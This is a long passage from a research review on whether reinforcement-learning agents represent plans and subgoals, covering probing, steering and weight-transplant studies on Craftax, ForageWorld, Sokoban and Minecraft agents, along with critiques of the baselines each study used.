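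Naderi and colleagues also repeated their tests on copies of the agent saved during training. As the agent became successful at collecting an achievement, its critic became more likely to rank the related states correctly. Researchers could also run next-target probes on saved copies. If the activations predicted the next target better than the observation did only after the agent had learned to make iron tools, that would be more interesting than one high score at the end of training, though a growing memory of the map could produce the same pattern.

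*Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) includes a checklist of findings about planning in agents trained by reinforcement learning. The first item requires probes to recover information about future consequences from the agent's internal state, with performance "substantially exceeding an appropriate baseline". Moon and colleagues report no such baseline, and Bush's probes didn't outperform their baseline. Another item requires the representations to predict consequences over multiple future steps, not only the next action. The next achievement can be hundreds of steps away, but it is only one event. A probe that predicts it correctly doesn't show whether the agent represents the steps leading to it or anything after it.

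## Destinations and subgoals many steps ahead

Probes for the next item or achievement predict only one event ahead. An agent that crosses a large map to return to a feeding ground has to set off long before it eats, so a chosen destination should be easier to distinguish from a reaction to the current screen. Simmons-Edler and colleagues built ForageWorld, a survival game based on Craftax, to make agents travel like this. They report that a linear decoder can predict an agent's position 50 to 100 steps ahead from its hidden state, and they interpret this as a sign of planning.

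### The ForageWorld agent

Each episode takes place in a new world of 96 by 96 cells. The agent starts in the centre and sees an area of 9 by 11 cells, about 1 per cent of the map. Cows appear at fixed places and wander from there. Once the agent has eaten the cows in a patch, new ones are slow to appear, so it has to go elsewhere and come back later. Lakes never run out of water. Predators chase the agent when they have a clear view of it.

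The reward depends only on how many of the agent's four levels (health, food, drink and energy) are above half. The agent gets no reward just for reaching a distant patch or making a pickaxe, although Crafter does reward making a pickaxe.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues trained the agent, a recurrent network with a hidden state of 512 activations, with PPO for three billion steps. In a new world, it first makes loops out from its starting point, each in a new direction, and later travels more directly between food patches it has already found. Agents without memory went round in small loops and died much sooner, so this behaviour requires memory, but an agent can remember where food was without having chosen it as a destination.

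The main agents also had a second task during training, which was to report their own position relative to the starting point. A small extra layer computes this estimate, p̂, from the same hidden state that feeds the policy and the critic. Alongside the usual PPO objective, training reduces the squared error

‖p̂ₜ − pₜ‖²

where pₜ is the true position at step t. This gives the hidden state a reason to contain the agent's present position in a form that is easy to read.

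### Reading a future position from the hidden state

For each interval Δ, Simmons-Edler and colleagues fitted a separate linear decoder that used the hidden state to predict the agent's two coordinates Δ steps later. Negative intervals refer to the past, so the decoder for Δ = −50 predicts where the agent was 50 steps earlier. They used ridge regression, trained each decoder on the first 75 per cent of every episode and tested it on the remaining 25 per cent.

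A decoder's measured error depends heavily on how steps are split between training and test data. Berg (2025), a co-author of the ForageWorld paper, showed this in *Spatial Representation Learned in the Recurrent Memory of Artificial Neural Agents*, which studied closely related agents with a different kind of recurrent network. When Berg split the steps of one episode at random, the decoder's error was implausibly low even for positions 1,000 steps away, because the decoder could estimate when a state had occurred and interpolate the position from training steps on either side. Training on 30 episodes reduced the problem but did not remove it.

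When Berg trained on the earlier steps and tested on the later ones, the error levelled off at about 10 cells, roughly the width of the agent's view. It stayed below the displacement baseline only within about 100 steps in either direction. Berg treats an error equal to this baseline as complete ignorance of where the agent is. Simmons-Edler and colleagues plot their error curves alongside a displacement baseline but give no values, so Berg's figures give the best idea of the scale.

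The claim is stronger in a later account than in the paper. In the paper, decoding is better than chance "up to" 50 to 100 steps ahead. In an April 2026 account of the work, Simmons-Edler and colleagues write that the agent predicts its future position with high accuracy "at least" that far ahead, and call this "a strong indicator of planning".

### What the present position already predicts

A decoder can beat the displacement baseline without any plan to read. The agent moves at most one cell per step, so in 20 steps it can't be more than 20 moves from where it is now. Let σ be the spread of one coordinate over an episode, and ρ the correlation between the coordinate now and its value Δ steps later. The best linear prediction from the present coordinate alone then has an error of

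σ√(1 − ρ²)

If σ is 10 cells and ρ is 0.8, the error is 6 cells, whereas always guessing the average position gives an error of 10. The paper describes the baseline as "average displacement per timestep", which could instead mean how far the agent typically travels in the interval. That distance is σ√(2(1 − ρ)), or 6.3 cells here. Predicting from the present position still gives a slightly smaller error, because the decoder can allow for the agent's tendency to drift back towards the middle of its range.

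Other regularities also help the decoder predict where the agent will be. An agent that has walked east for ten steps will probably be further east soon. The agents slept for about 26 per cent of steps, and a sleeping agent can't move, so its position 20 steps later is often the same. They also returned to the starting point from time to time. Because each episode supplied both training and test steps, the decoder could learn which parts of that map the agent tended to use. Simmons-Edler and colleagues varied the number of maps and found that one decoder worked across many of them, but testing it on maps it had never seen would be a stricter check.

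Two of their results suggest that the decoder relies mainly on the present position. The first is that it failed when they asked for positions relative to the agent instead of the starting point. A future position is the present position plus the movement in between. If the decoder can't predict the movement, its success with the future position must come largely from the present one. (In one passage they define these coordinates relative to the agent's body orientation. The label would then turn whenever the agent turned, and the failure would be less informative.)

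The second result is that decoding works about equally far into the past and the future. The agent's present position would explain this without memory or planning, since it is as closely related to where the agent was 50 steps ago as to where it will be in 50 steps. However, the decoders for past and future positions used overlapping but different sets of activations, and the sets diverged as the interval grew. The decoders were therefore probably using more than the present position, though heading and memory could explain the difference as well as a plan could.

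The ablation that removes the position-reporting task is the result most relevant to the planning claim. Without that task, past and future positions could be decoded only at chance level, and Berg's agents also failed to develop a readable position. Training the agent to report its present position may have been enough to make its future position readable, even though, as Simmons-Edler and colleagues emphasise, nothing in training rewarded it for planning or for predicting the future.

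Agents without the reporting task nevertheless moved in much the same way, and did worse only in large maps. They may have navigated using information that a linear decoder can't read, or using simpler cues. Either way, an agent can show much of this planning-like movement even if a linear decoder can't read its future position. Pruning also suggests that performance doesn't depend closely on decoding accuracy. When Simmons-Edler and colleagues removed 90 per cent of the recurrent network's weights during training, decoding improved but performance stayed about the same.

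A stronger comparison would give the baseline the agent's current position, its last few moves, its four levels and the patches it has visited. To beat that baseline, the hidden state would have to predict a turn before the agent makes it.

### Which patch the agent returns to

Even a perfect decoder of an agent's position 100 steps ahead would output only two coordinates, which don't show whether the agent is going there for food or water. The agent may also do several other things before it gets there, since in 100 steps an average ForageWorld agent eats about once, drinks three or four times and sleeps for 26 steps.

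Simmons-Edler and colleagues approached the question of purpose through behaviour, by modelling which food patch an agent chose to revisit. For each patch, the model estimates the probability p that the agent chose it:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

Each x describes the agent's history with the patch, and each β measures how strongly that feature affects the odds of a return. One model was fitted to 7,978 observations from five agents.

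| History of the patch | Coefficient | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Time since the last visit | −0.598 | 0.55 |
| Cows seen there | 0.531 | 1.70 |
| Error in the agent's reported position there | 0.095 | 1.10 |
| Encounters with predators | −0.093 | 0.91 |
| Rate of eating there | −0.080 | 0.92 |
| Time spent there | −0.064 | 0.94 |
| Rate of drinking there | 0.007 | 1.01 |

The last column gives the change in odds for one unit of each variable. The standard errors suggest that one unit is one standard deviation. If so, the agents mainly returned to patches they had visited recently and where they had seen many cows. They were slightly less likely to return to a patch where they had eaten more, which makes sense because eating depletes it.

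The model leaves out the distance to the patch. A recently visited patch is likely to be close, so the largest coefficient may partly reflect a preference for short walks. Berg fitted a similar model that included distance and found that the agent preferred both nearby and recently visited patches. Hunger had no significant effect on the choice in that model.

The smaller effects are unreliable. Predators and drinking each mattered in only one of the two models. The caption to the ForageWorld results describes a mild preference for patches where the agent had spent more time, but the coefficient in the full results is negative, while Berg found a positive one.

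The model also explains little about individual choices. Its log-likelihood of −5,019.4 corresponds to a typical probability of 0.53 for the right answer, compared with 0.50 for a coin toss. Simmons-Edler and colleagues (2026) write that the agent plans its revisits up to hundreds of steps ahead. The model shows that choices depend on what happened at a patch earlier in the episode, possibly hundreds of steps before, but it can't show when the agent made the choice, because the researchers set that moment at 50 steps before each meal.

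A rule like "when no food is in view, walk towards the nearest place that had many cows" would produce the two large coefficients. The rule requires memory, but the agent could apply it afresh at every step without remembering which patch it had chosen. Simmons-Edler and colleagues acknowledge that behaviour alone can hardly distinguish planning from moment-to-moment decisions based on memory, or from a simple heuristic. They therefore examine the hidden state, but a position decoded from it is ambiguous in the same way. A more direct test would use places that offer both cows and water, and check whether the agent's hidden state on the way there can be used to predict which it will consume first.

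### Comparing inner states with the present state

An earlier experiment in Sokoban used a stricter baseline. In *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024) trained networks to predict an agent's next five actions, and counted a prediction as correct only if all five actions were correct. The baseline network received the board and the agent's current action. Another network also received the agent's inner state, meaning the intermediate results the agent had computed while choosing that action.

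MuZero is an agent that searches through simulated moves before it acts. When the predictor was given the sequence of moves that the search had favoured, its accuracy rose from 40 to 87 per cent. MuZero's inner state contained an explicit plan, which the agent usually followed.

Chung and colleagues also tested two agents without a built-in planner. DRC is a recurrent agent that plays better when given extra time to compute, which suggests some form of planning. IMPALA shows no signs of planning. The inner states of both agents improved the predictions moderately. Chung and colleagues suggest that the activations may contain a plan, or may represent the board in a form that is easier to learn from. The second explanation is the natural one for IMPALA, since its activations came from a convolutional network that processes the board. A moderate gain over a sensible baseline, such as the present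 state, is therefore weak evidence of a plan.

Another test by Chung and colleagues makes the plan explanation less likely for DRC too. They painted a random empty square blue and tried to predict whether the agent would stand on it within five steps. The inner states of DRC and IMPALA didn't help. They suggest that the agents ignored the colour because it had no effect on reward. But the predictor's input included the blue square, so a clearly stored route should have helped anyway. They left the inner workings of these agents to later research, and Bush and colleagues have since decoded plans from a recurrent Sokoban agent.

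### Subgoals that the experimenters know

In ForageWorld, researchers have to infer the agent's destination from where it later went. Kobayashi and colleagues avoided this by prescribing the order in which their expert agents visited coloured squares. The board is a 7-by-7 grid with eight coloured squares and four walls in random places. Each of the four subgoals is a pair of colours to visit in order, and each of the 16 training tasks is a sequence of three subgoals. Stepping on a wrong colour ends the episode.

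This is a cleaner test than next-item probing because the label is correct from the first step of a trip, whatever happens later. It is also cleaner because the observation shows the whole board but not the required order, so the same screen can occur with different subgoals.

The sequence model was a six-layer transformer trained to predict the experts' play without subgoal labels. Linear probes identified the subgoal with about 50 per cent accuracy from the middle layers onwards, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. In models trained for longer, accuracy fell again near the output.

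However, the squares that an expert has already visited partly reveal the subgoal. In the 16 training tasks, each pair is followed by only two of the other three pairs. Someone who knew these tasks and remembered the last coloured square would be certain of the subgoal halfway through a pair, but would have a 50 per cent chance of guessing it at the start of the second and third pairs and a 25 per cent chance at the start of the episode. If every walk between squares took equally long, this person would be right about 71 per cent of the time without looking at the expert's direction.

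An accuracy of 50 per cent could therefore come from a partial memory of visited squares. However, the probes became more confident as an expert's walk went on, which suggests the model also used the direction of movement. A baseline probe trained on the list of visited squares would show how much the direction of movement adds to the accuracy.

### Making the sequence model pursue a subgoal

Kobayashi and colleagues also tested whether they could make the model pursue a subgoal by changing its activations. They inserted a controller between two layers, which replaces the activations e with

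e + Ue

where U is a table of learned weights. They trained one U for each subgoal on labelled recordings and left the model's own weights unchanged. Then they let the model act in the game and switched on the controllers in the order that the task required.

The test task had 12 squares, twice as many as the training tasks, and none of its changes from one pair to the next had occurred in training. The controlled model solved it with a high success rate. A single fixed controller could take the model through all the moves of a subgoal, wherever the squares were.

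The controllers worked best near the middle of the network, although probes could still decode the subgoal from later layers. Kobayashi and colleagues think the layers after the middle gradually translate the subgoal into the next action. If so, a change close to the output would come too late to redirect the model. In a Crafter agent, the layer with the best probe score may therefore be a poor place to intervene.

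The controllers share a weakness with probes because both have their own weights. Training could have led each U to produce the right behaviour by a route the model doesn't normally use. The experiment shows that the later layers can carry out a subgoal over many steps once they receive a suitable signal. It is weaker evidence that the uncontrolled model relies on the pattern the probes detect.

Kobayashi and colleagues therefore tried to find the controllers without subgoal labels. A second network, the metacontroller, reads the model's activations and produces a code z that determines which controller to apply. At each step it proposes a new code z̃ and mixes it with the old one:

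zₜ = βₜz̃ₜ + (1 − βₜ)zₜ₋₁

When β is near 0, the old code stays in place, and when β is near 1, the new one replaces it. The metacontroller received no labels marking when the subgoal changed, but β jumped to nearly 1 almost exactly at those moments. During training, the metacontroller could use the whole recording, including future steps, which an ordinary agent cannot do.

This alignment disappeared when Kobayashi and colleagues trained the model and the metacontroller together from the start. The metacontroller then usually switched only once, at the beginning. They conclude that learning to predict actions had already organised the first model's activations around subgoals.

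They tested the codes on a simulated four-legged robot that walks between coloured squares. They collected codes that were active when the robot reached a particular square, then inserted them at step 30 in new layouts, when the robot might have been heading elsewhere. This raised the share of runs in which it reached the intended square from 23 to 36 per cent. In another test, the robot had to go directly from one square to another, a sequence that was not in its training. Inserting the code for the second square raised the success rate from 10 to 24 per cent.

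Most of these attempts still failed. But reaching the same square from a new position requires different leg movements, so a code that specified only the next movement would be unlikely to help. The codes seem to contain something about the destination itself, which is more than the ForageWorld decoders show. The main limitation is that the sequence model learned by predicting experts that were already pursuing the subgoals, whereas a Craftax agent trained only on reward would have to develop its subgoals without such examples.

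### Keys with and without doors

A key is a subgoal only if there is something to unlock. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) uses this fact to test GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model that received each grid as text and chose one move at a time. When a locked door blocked the way to the goal, the model collected the key and reached the goal in every run. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs. It made few unnecessary moves on these grids, but 75 per cent of those moves were towards the key.

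In a third set of grids, two equally short paths led to the goal and a useless key lay on one of them. The model picked up the key in 67.3 per cent of runs. The researchers interpret this as a bias towards the key, though the figure would be more informative if compared with how often the model took the same path when there was no key. Its success rate was 71.4 per cent with the key and 75.5 per cent without it. The researchers suggest that the model learned from its training text to associate keys with progress in games, and that the instructions don't fully suppress the association. If so, the model makes some of its trips to a key because the object is familiar, even though the same trip would look like a sensible subgoal in a grid with a door.

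The researchers probed the model for plans in grids with a single goal and no keys, not in these grids, so the results can't show whether it represents a key as a means of opening a door. The probes also revealed how the decodable plan changes as the model reasons. The best decoder predicted the next move with 41.5 per cent accuracy before the model wrote out its reasoning and 66.49 per cent afterwards, but for sequences of five or more moves, activations from before the reasoning gave better predictions than those from after it.

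A decoder could work out a route itself from a map in the activations. Nonlinear probes did find a rough map there, which placed the goal within two cells of its true position on average, even on the largest grids. To make it harder for the decoder to work out a route, the researchers had it predict all ten moves at once, so that it couldn't build later moves on earlier ones. They also compared decoders of different sizes. If the decoder had been solving the maze itself, they would have expected the largest to be consistently the best, but it wasn't. However, they compared the decoders only with random guessing, not with a network that received the grid directly.

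They also tried to change the model's moves by copying in activations from a grid where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. This affected its moves only when they replaced the activations in all layers at once, either at the text describing the grid or just before the model's answer. Replacing the activations in a single layer at the positions where the probes had worked had no effect.

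## Changing what was decoded to see whether behaviour follows

Suppose a probe on a Crafter agent's hidden state predicts "stone". A researcher can test whether the agent uses the pattern behind that prediction by changing it to the pattern for "water" and letting the agent play on. If the agent then walks to a lake and drinks, the pattern probably helps control where it goes. This kind of test succeeded in Sokoban but failed in Craftax.

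### Steering and its controls

The row of a linear probe's weights for water, w, is also a direction in the space of activations, and steering adds a multiple of it:

g′ = g + αw

where g stands for the activations and α for the strength of the push. The probe's own score for water then rises by α‖w‖², whatever the agent does. In the earlier example with activations (2, 1) and weights (0, 1) for cow, adding the cow direction twice gives (2, 3), and the probe's probability for cow rises from 0.245 to 0.705. This follows from the arithmetic, so the evidence has to come from the agent's play.

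1. Choose starting positions where the agent has two workable options, and record which one it takes when left alone.
2. Restart from the same positions and add the direction for the other option at every step.
3. Count a success only if the agent reaches the new target and does something sensible there, such as drinking from the lake.
4. Repeat the test with several random directions of the same length.

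The random directions are necessary because any disturbance can make an agent leave its usual course, and with only two options, it will often take the other one. A stricter control would add the direction for a third target, such as a cow. If that also sends the agent to the lake, the effect was not specific to water.

Steering an agent too strongly can break it. Jucys and colleagues steered VPT, the Minecraft agent, with the difference between its activations in front of a tree and in an empty field. When they added three times this difference to an early layer, the agent kept punching the air even with no trees nearby, and it could no longer complete tasks it had managed before. When they subtracted it, the agent didn't punch a tree directly in front of it. The steering worked both times if judged only by the rate of punching, but an agent with the goal of getting wood would have looked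 for a tree instead of punching the air.

A push can also change the next action without changing the goal. If the agent turns towards the lake and then turns back to the stone one step later, the push has disrupted only a single decision. If the agent's behaviour doesn't change, it may still have a target, because it may use a different direction from the probe's, as seems to have happened in two of Allchin's training runs.

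### Decoding routes in Sokoban

Bush and colleagues ran the most successful version of this test. Their agent plays Sokoban on 8-by-8 boards, where it must push four boxes onto four targets. It can't pull boxes, so one bad push can make a level impossible. The agent is a DRC, the recurrent design that Chung and colleagues also tested. It learned from reward alone, yet solves 97.3 per cent of levels it has never seen. Its three recurrent layers each keep 32 activations for every square. The layers run three times before each move, and each run is called a "tick".

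The researchers labelled each square with the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. The scores below are macro F1, calculated from the F1 they report for each of the five possible labels (four directions and "never").

| Label | What the probe reads | Agent's activations (range over three layers) | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
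| Agent's next step onto the square | that square | 0.80 to 0.86 | 0.23 |
| Agent's next step onto the square | 3 by 3 squares around it | 0.88 to 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Next push of a box off the square | that square | 0.87 to 0.93 | 0.25 |
| Next push of a box off the square | 3 by 3 squares around it | 0.94 to 0.95 | 0.52 |

The gaps are large, but the baseline is weak. A probe on one square of the observation receives only that square's contents, such as empty floor, whereas the activations for that square already contain information from the rest of the board. Because the puzzle is deterministic and the trained agent always takes its most probable action, the opening board and the agent's weights determine its entire route. The scores show that the network has computed much of this route and stored it where a very small probe can read it, but not that the agent uses this information to choose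 its actions.

The results depended heavily on the choice of label. Bush and colleagues also trained probes on a whole layer to predict which action the agent would take one to ten steps later. These probes had 64 times as many parameters as the single-square ones but beat their baseline only slightly. The network seems to organise its route by place ("from this square, go left") rather than by time ("in four steps, go left"), so probing only for future actions would have missed most of it.

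The decoded routes also develop from tick to tick. When the researchers held the agent still for five steps at the start of 1,000 episodes, giving it 15 extra ticks, the probes' predictions of its later behaviour improved. Routes grew forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, often for several boxes at once. In one level, the first route took a box down a short corridor, where the agent would have blocked its own way to another box, but a longer route replaced it over the next few ticks. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route, the agent formed a new one. When they removed a wall to open a shorter route, the agent switched to it in some levels but not others.

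These are selected examples from handcrafted levels, but another set of levels provides a behavioural check. In these, a box stands next to a target at the mouth of a corridor, and a second box and target are at the far end. Pushing the first box onto its target earns an immediate reward but seals the corridor. The agent solved at least half of the levels without extra time when the corridor was 2 squares long, but to do so it needed two extra steps of standing still at 10 squares and three at 14. One would expect this if the agent builds its route backwards from the far end, a few squares at a time, and the route has to reach the entrance before the agent makes its first push.

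### Making the agent take the longer route

To test whether the agent follows the decoded routes, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short and a long option. In 200 levels, the agent could take either of two paths to the boxes, and in another 200, it could push a box to its target by either of two routes. Each set consists of 25 designs, reflected and rotated. Without intervention, the agent takes the short option.

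At every step, the researchers added the probe's "never" direction to the squares along the short option. Until the agent had made the first move of the long option, they also added the probe's direction for that move to the square where it happens. A run counted as a success only if the agent solved the whole level using the long option, so merely confusing the agent would not count.

| Layer | Agent's path: probe directions (%) | Agent's path: random directions (%) | Box's route: probe directions (%) | Box's route: random directions (%) |
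|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

Random directions of similar length succeeded surprisingly often. This may be because any disturbance on the short path makes the agent avoid it, and taking the only other path counts as a success. For the agent's path, the standard deviation over five random probes was 33 to 38 percentage points, so some random directions must have worked well and others hardly at all. A study that used only one could therefore have found either a high or a low success rate. The trained probes' results varied much less, with standard deviations of at most 2.4 points.

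Interventions succeeded less often when they were too weak or too strong. Adding directions to more squares of the long option helped at low strengths but hurt at high ones. The researchers attribute the harm at high strengths to activations leaving the range that the network normally produces.

In these levels the researchers specified both what the agent should avoid and where it should start. Another of their experiments comes closer to testing for a subgoal. They made 200 more corridor levels, none of which the agent solves without extra time. In one version, they added only the direction representing that the agent will later step onto the corridor's entrance square. This was highly successful at layer 2. The agent pushed the box out of the way, entered the corridor and solved the level.

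That edit contained no instruction about the box. Pushing the box aside earns nothing and gives up the immediate reward for pushing it onto the target. The agent took an unrewarded earlier step because of a later one that the researchers had written into its plan, as an agent with subgoals should. When they instead added the direction for pushing the box aside, the edit worked no better than a random one at layer 2 but much better than the entrance edit at layer 3. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network detects conflicts between routes at layer 2 or between layers 2 and 3.

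They also followed the agent through its first 50 million steps of training. Versions whose plans were easier to decode gained more from extra time before the first move. Many abilities improve together during training, so this correlation is weaker evidence than the interventions.

### How the network builds a route

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism in another DRC agent. They read the activations directly, without probes. Each layer keeps 32 activations per square, which form 32 "channels", each a map of the board. They inspected all 96 channels in the three layers and classed 59 as path channels. In one for pushing a box right, for instance, a high activation at a square means that a box there will go right.

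Suppose a box stands in column 3 and its target is in column 6 of the same row. The agent has to push the box right from columns 3, 4 and 5. The network first activates the box-right channel at the box, in column 3, and next to the target, in column 5. Learned weights then spread the activation along the row, forwards from the box and backwards from the target, which fills in column 4. The weights that allow a route to turn a corner are weaker, so the network favours going straight where it can.

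Obstacles produce negative activations, which the same weights carry back along a route until the route disappears. If two routes for a box compete, the stronger one suppresses the weaker. The researchers confirmed this in a level with two equally good routes, where both stayed active after they removed the connections between the box-down and box-right channels. They also multiplied the weights that extend routes by 1.4, and the agent then solved a 40-by-40 level, although it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards. They found the same main components in four other networks they trained separately.

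One of their experiments tests whether the agent relies on a stored plan or a reactive policy. They erased what the path channels had carried over from earlier steps and let the network recompute those channels from the observation. The solve rate fell by 57.6 per cent. It fell by only 10.5 per cent when they did the same to the 37 other channels, and by 41.3 per cent when they did it to 37 randomly chosen path channels. Sokoban shows the whole board, so the agent could still see the full position and had lost only the results of its earlier computation.

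Taufeeque and colleagues also measured how often an edit made the agent take a different next action that they had chosen. Editing channels that hold only the next action produced the highest scores, 98.9 and 99.7 per cent. Those edits leave the rest of the planned route unchanged, so a high score on this measure isn't evidence that the plan changed.

By the same measure, editing the channels for box movements worked in 86.3 per cent of cases and editing along the probes' directions worked in 82.5 per cent, a gap about as large as the uncertainty. For the agent's own movements, the figures were 53.2 and 20.7 per cent. The researchers say the probes did worse because they also give weight to channels that merely correlate with the route. They also point out that the agent-movement channels matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, but that would limit both kinds of edit, so it doesn't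 explain the gap. The 20.7 per cent doesn't contradict the 98.8 per cent that Bush and colleagues report, because their test edited many squares at once, in levels designed around two routes.

### Why a puzzle favours stored plans

Sokoban suits this kind of planning unusually well. The whole board is visible and nothing moves unless the agent moves it, so a route worked out at the first step is still valid 30 steps later. A single wrong push can lose the level, which makes early planning worthwhile. Bush and colleagues add that the boxes and targets are obvious places to start searching forwards and backwards, whereas in many environments it is hard to say where to start.

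A Craftax agent sees only a small part of its world, and the cows and monsters in it keep moving, so a route planned square by square would soon be out of date. Apart from death, most mistakes only waste time. The agent also collects a reward at nearly every stage of the tool chain, so it can make a lot of progress with simple rules for reacting to visible resources. If it stores anything, a rough target such as "the iron to the north" would be more useful than a list of squares.

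The design of the Sokoban agent also made the plans easier to find. DRC keeps separate activations for every square, so the researchers knew which activations to probe and which to change. The Craftax agent is a transformer without this square-by-square layout. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a Sokoban agent of a different design and in a DRC agent that plays Mini PacMan, but they consider it an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

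Sokoban is also a limited test because every level has the same goal. The interventions could change how the agent got the boxes onto the targets, but could not give it a different goal. In Craftax, an agent can pursue many different goals.

### Transplanting weights in Craftax

In his Craftax study, Bush added the directions from his next-target probes to the agent's activations, but this did not make the agent pursue other goals. The result fits his conclusion that the agent holds no explicit goal, but it is weak evidence. His probes had predicted the next target no better than probes on the observation, so their directions may have represented things like holding a pickaxe or having stone nearby. He also doesn't report which layers he edited or how strongly he scaled the directions, and a poor choice of either could explain the failure.

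Bush then tried changing the weights, using a four-step procedure. Even if the activations contain no goal that a researcher can swap, some weights might determine how strongly the agent responds to cows or coal.

1. Copy the trained agent and train the copy for another 50 million steps in a version of Craftax that rewards only one thing, such as killing cows. Penalise changes to the weights, so that most of them barely move.
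2. Rank the weights by how much they changed.
3. Transplant the most-changed weights into the original agent and leave its other weights alone.
4. Let this agent play 1,000 episodes and measure how much of the new reward it collects.

He used 12 rewards. Four were for killing a particular creature (cows, snails, zombies or skeletons), four for gathering coal, iron, stone or wood, two for making torches or arrows, and two for placing stone on water or lava. Transplanting between 500 and 50,000 of the agent's 5 million weights, or 0.01 to 1 per cent, was enough to make the original agent do as well as the fine-tuned copy. After receiving 50,000 weights from the torch copy, for example, it made torches, which takes wood, coal and a crafting table.

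Bush also compared which weights had changed. Copies trained on similar tasks, such as hunting zombies and hunting skeletons, had many of their most-changed weights in common. When he repeated the fine-tuning five times for the same reward, in different random worlds, many of the same weights changed every time. If each run had picked 25,000 weights at random, the expected number common to all five would be

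5,000,000 × 0.005⁵ ≈ 0.00002

which is effectively none. But beating chance is easy here. All five copies started from the same network, and some of its weights may move readily under any reward. The greater overlap between similar tasks is better evidence that the weights have something to do with particular tasks.

He also transplanted the weights for two rewards together, averaging any weight that appeared in both sets. The agent then mostly pursued both rewards. The two changes therefore seem to work side by side, whereas they would probably compete if the agent had a single slot for its current goal.

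Bush interprets the agent as having goal-specific reflexes. Seeing coal, for instance, may immediately make certain actions more attractive, and fine-tuning on coal strengthens that association. He found no general mechanism for long-term reasoning that he could direct towards any goal, because each set of weights was tied to its own task. He leaves open whether the weights evaluate actions by how well they serve a goal or simply trigger them.

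### Old goals or new ones

It is hard to draw conclusions about the original agent from this experiment, because the new reward determined which weights changed and what they changed to. The transplanted weights may have strengthened an existing tendency to hunt cows or installed a new one.

Some facts favour the first possibility. The original agent could already hunt cows and mine coal, since Craftax rewards most of these tasks the first time the agent completes them. The 500 weights seem more likely to raise the priority of an existing skill than to contain the skill itself. But 50 million steps is 5 per cent of the agent's original training, which is plenty of time to learn a new preference. The method also worked for placing stone on water, which Bush lists as a useful way of getting around, not as a task the normal game rewards. So a successful transplant doesn't establish that the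 agent had been pursuing the task for its own sake.

Two further experiments could help separate these possibilities. The first would take the weights that changed most when a copy was fine-tuned to hunt cows and set them to zero in the original agent. If those weights already made the agent hunt cows, this should reduce its cow hunting more than its other activities, and more than zeroing the same number of random weights would. The second would fine-tune another copy on something the original agent never had a reason to do, such as walking in circles round a table. If changing 500 weights were enough for that as well, the small number would not be evidence of an existing goal.

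Neither experiment would show that the agent gathers coal *for* torches. Even if an agent with the torch weights stopped gathering coal once it had enough, as if coal were only a means, a reactive rule could produce the same behaviour, because the agent's inventory is part of its input.

### Looking inside VPT

VPT is a much larger agent, with 250 million weights. When it succeeds in making a diamond pickaxe, it takes 3 to 10 minutes, but its memory covers only 6.4 seconds. To find out how it keeps to such a long sequence, Jucys and colleagues examined its attention, the transformer mechanism that sets how much each remembered frame contributes to the current computation. VPT has 64 attention heads, each of which weights the frames differently.

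Together, the heads always gave high weight to the last three or four frames. They also repeatedly attended to certain earlier frames, such as one with the message that appears after the agent makes a stone pickaxe. Jucys and colleagues suggest that these key frames help the agent identify which part of the task it has reached, though they call the examples speculative. If they are right, the agent retains information about the step it has finished and could work out the next step afresh each time.

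One head looks more like a signal of what comes next. Its output takes on a distinct pattern as soon as the agent has finished the previous subtask, and the pattern lasts while the agent selects a crafting table, jumps, places the table under itself and opens its menu. This happens whenever the agent needs that menu. The pattern is a good candidate for a short-range subgoal because it starts before a series of different actions and ends once the menu is open. But the researchers found it by looking at plots, and they report no test of whether changing it stops the agent from opening the menu.

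An earlier study, *Mining the Diamond Miner* (2023), identified a head that encodes attacking, the action with which the agent chops trees and mines stone. Removing the head had little effect on the agent's performance. Results from Jucys and colleagues suggest that this may be because the agent is often almost certain to attack. They removed each of the 8,192 attention outputs in turn, for every frame of a 15-second recording. The most influential outputs in the first layer belonged to the same head, but no single removal made a difference when the agent was almost certain to attack or almost certain not to. In front of a tree, the probability of attacking is often above 99.99 per cent. Even if removing the head had stopped the attacks, it would have shown where an action comes from, not where a subgoal does, because the agent attacks trees, stone and ore for different purposes.

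One of their experiments changed the scene instead of the network. They placed a villager in brown clothes under tree leaves and kept him in place with invisible barriers. In about 30 per cent of episodes, the agent punched the villager to death, which takes around 20 punches, apparently because it mistook him for a tree trunk. In one run, it then opened its inventory, as it normally does after chopping a tree, although it had collected nothing.

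A reactive policy that attacks anything brown under green leaves would behave like this, and so would an agent that had "get wood" as a subgoal and misidentified the villager. The empty inventory check fits a learned routine slightly better, since an agent keeping track of its wood would have had nothing to check, but this evidence comes from a single run.

No published study appears to have trained a probe for subgoals on VPT, and Jucys and colleagues report no such probe. *Mining the Diamond Miner* set out to analyse the network's circuits to decode subtasks such as making an iron pickaxe, and the main finding in its summary is the attack head.

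A scene from the villager experiments would suit such a probe. With one villager under leaves on the left and another on the right, the agent went to each about half the time in roughly 100 runs. VPT samples its actions, so if left and right are equally likely, the choice is random and no probe could predict it beforehand. Once the agent has started towards one villager, an experimenter could turn the camera back to the middle, probe the activations for the chosen side, then swap the decoded side and see whether the agent goes to the other villager.

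## Judging whether the agent holds a subgoal or reacts to its situation

If swapping the decoded side sent VPT to the other villager, the pattern behind the probe's prediction would be helping to steer the agent. It would take separate evidence to show that the agent was going there for wood, and to show that it was seeking the wood to make a table.

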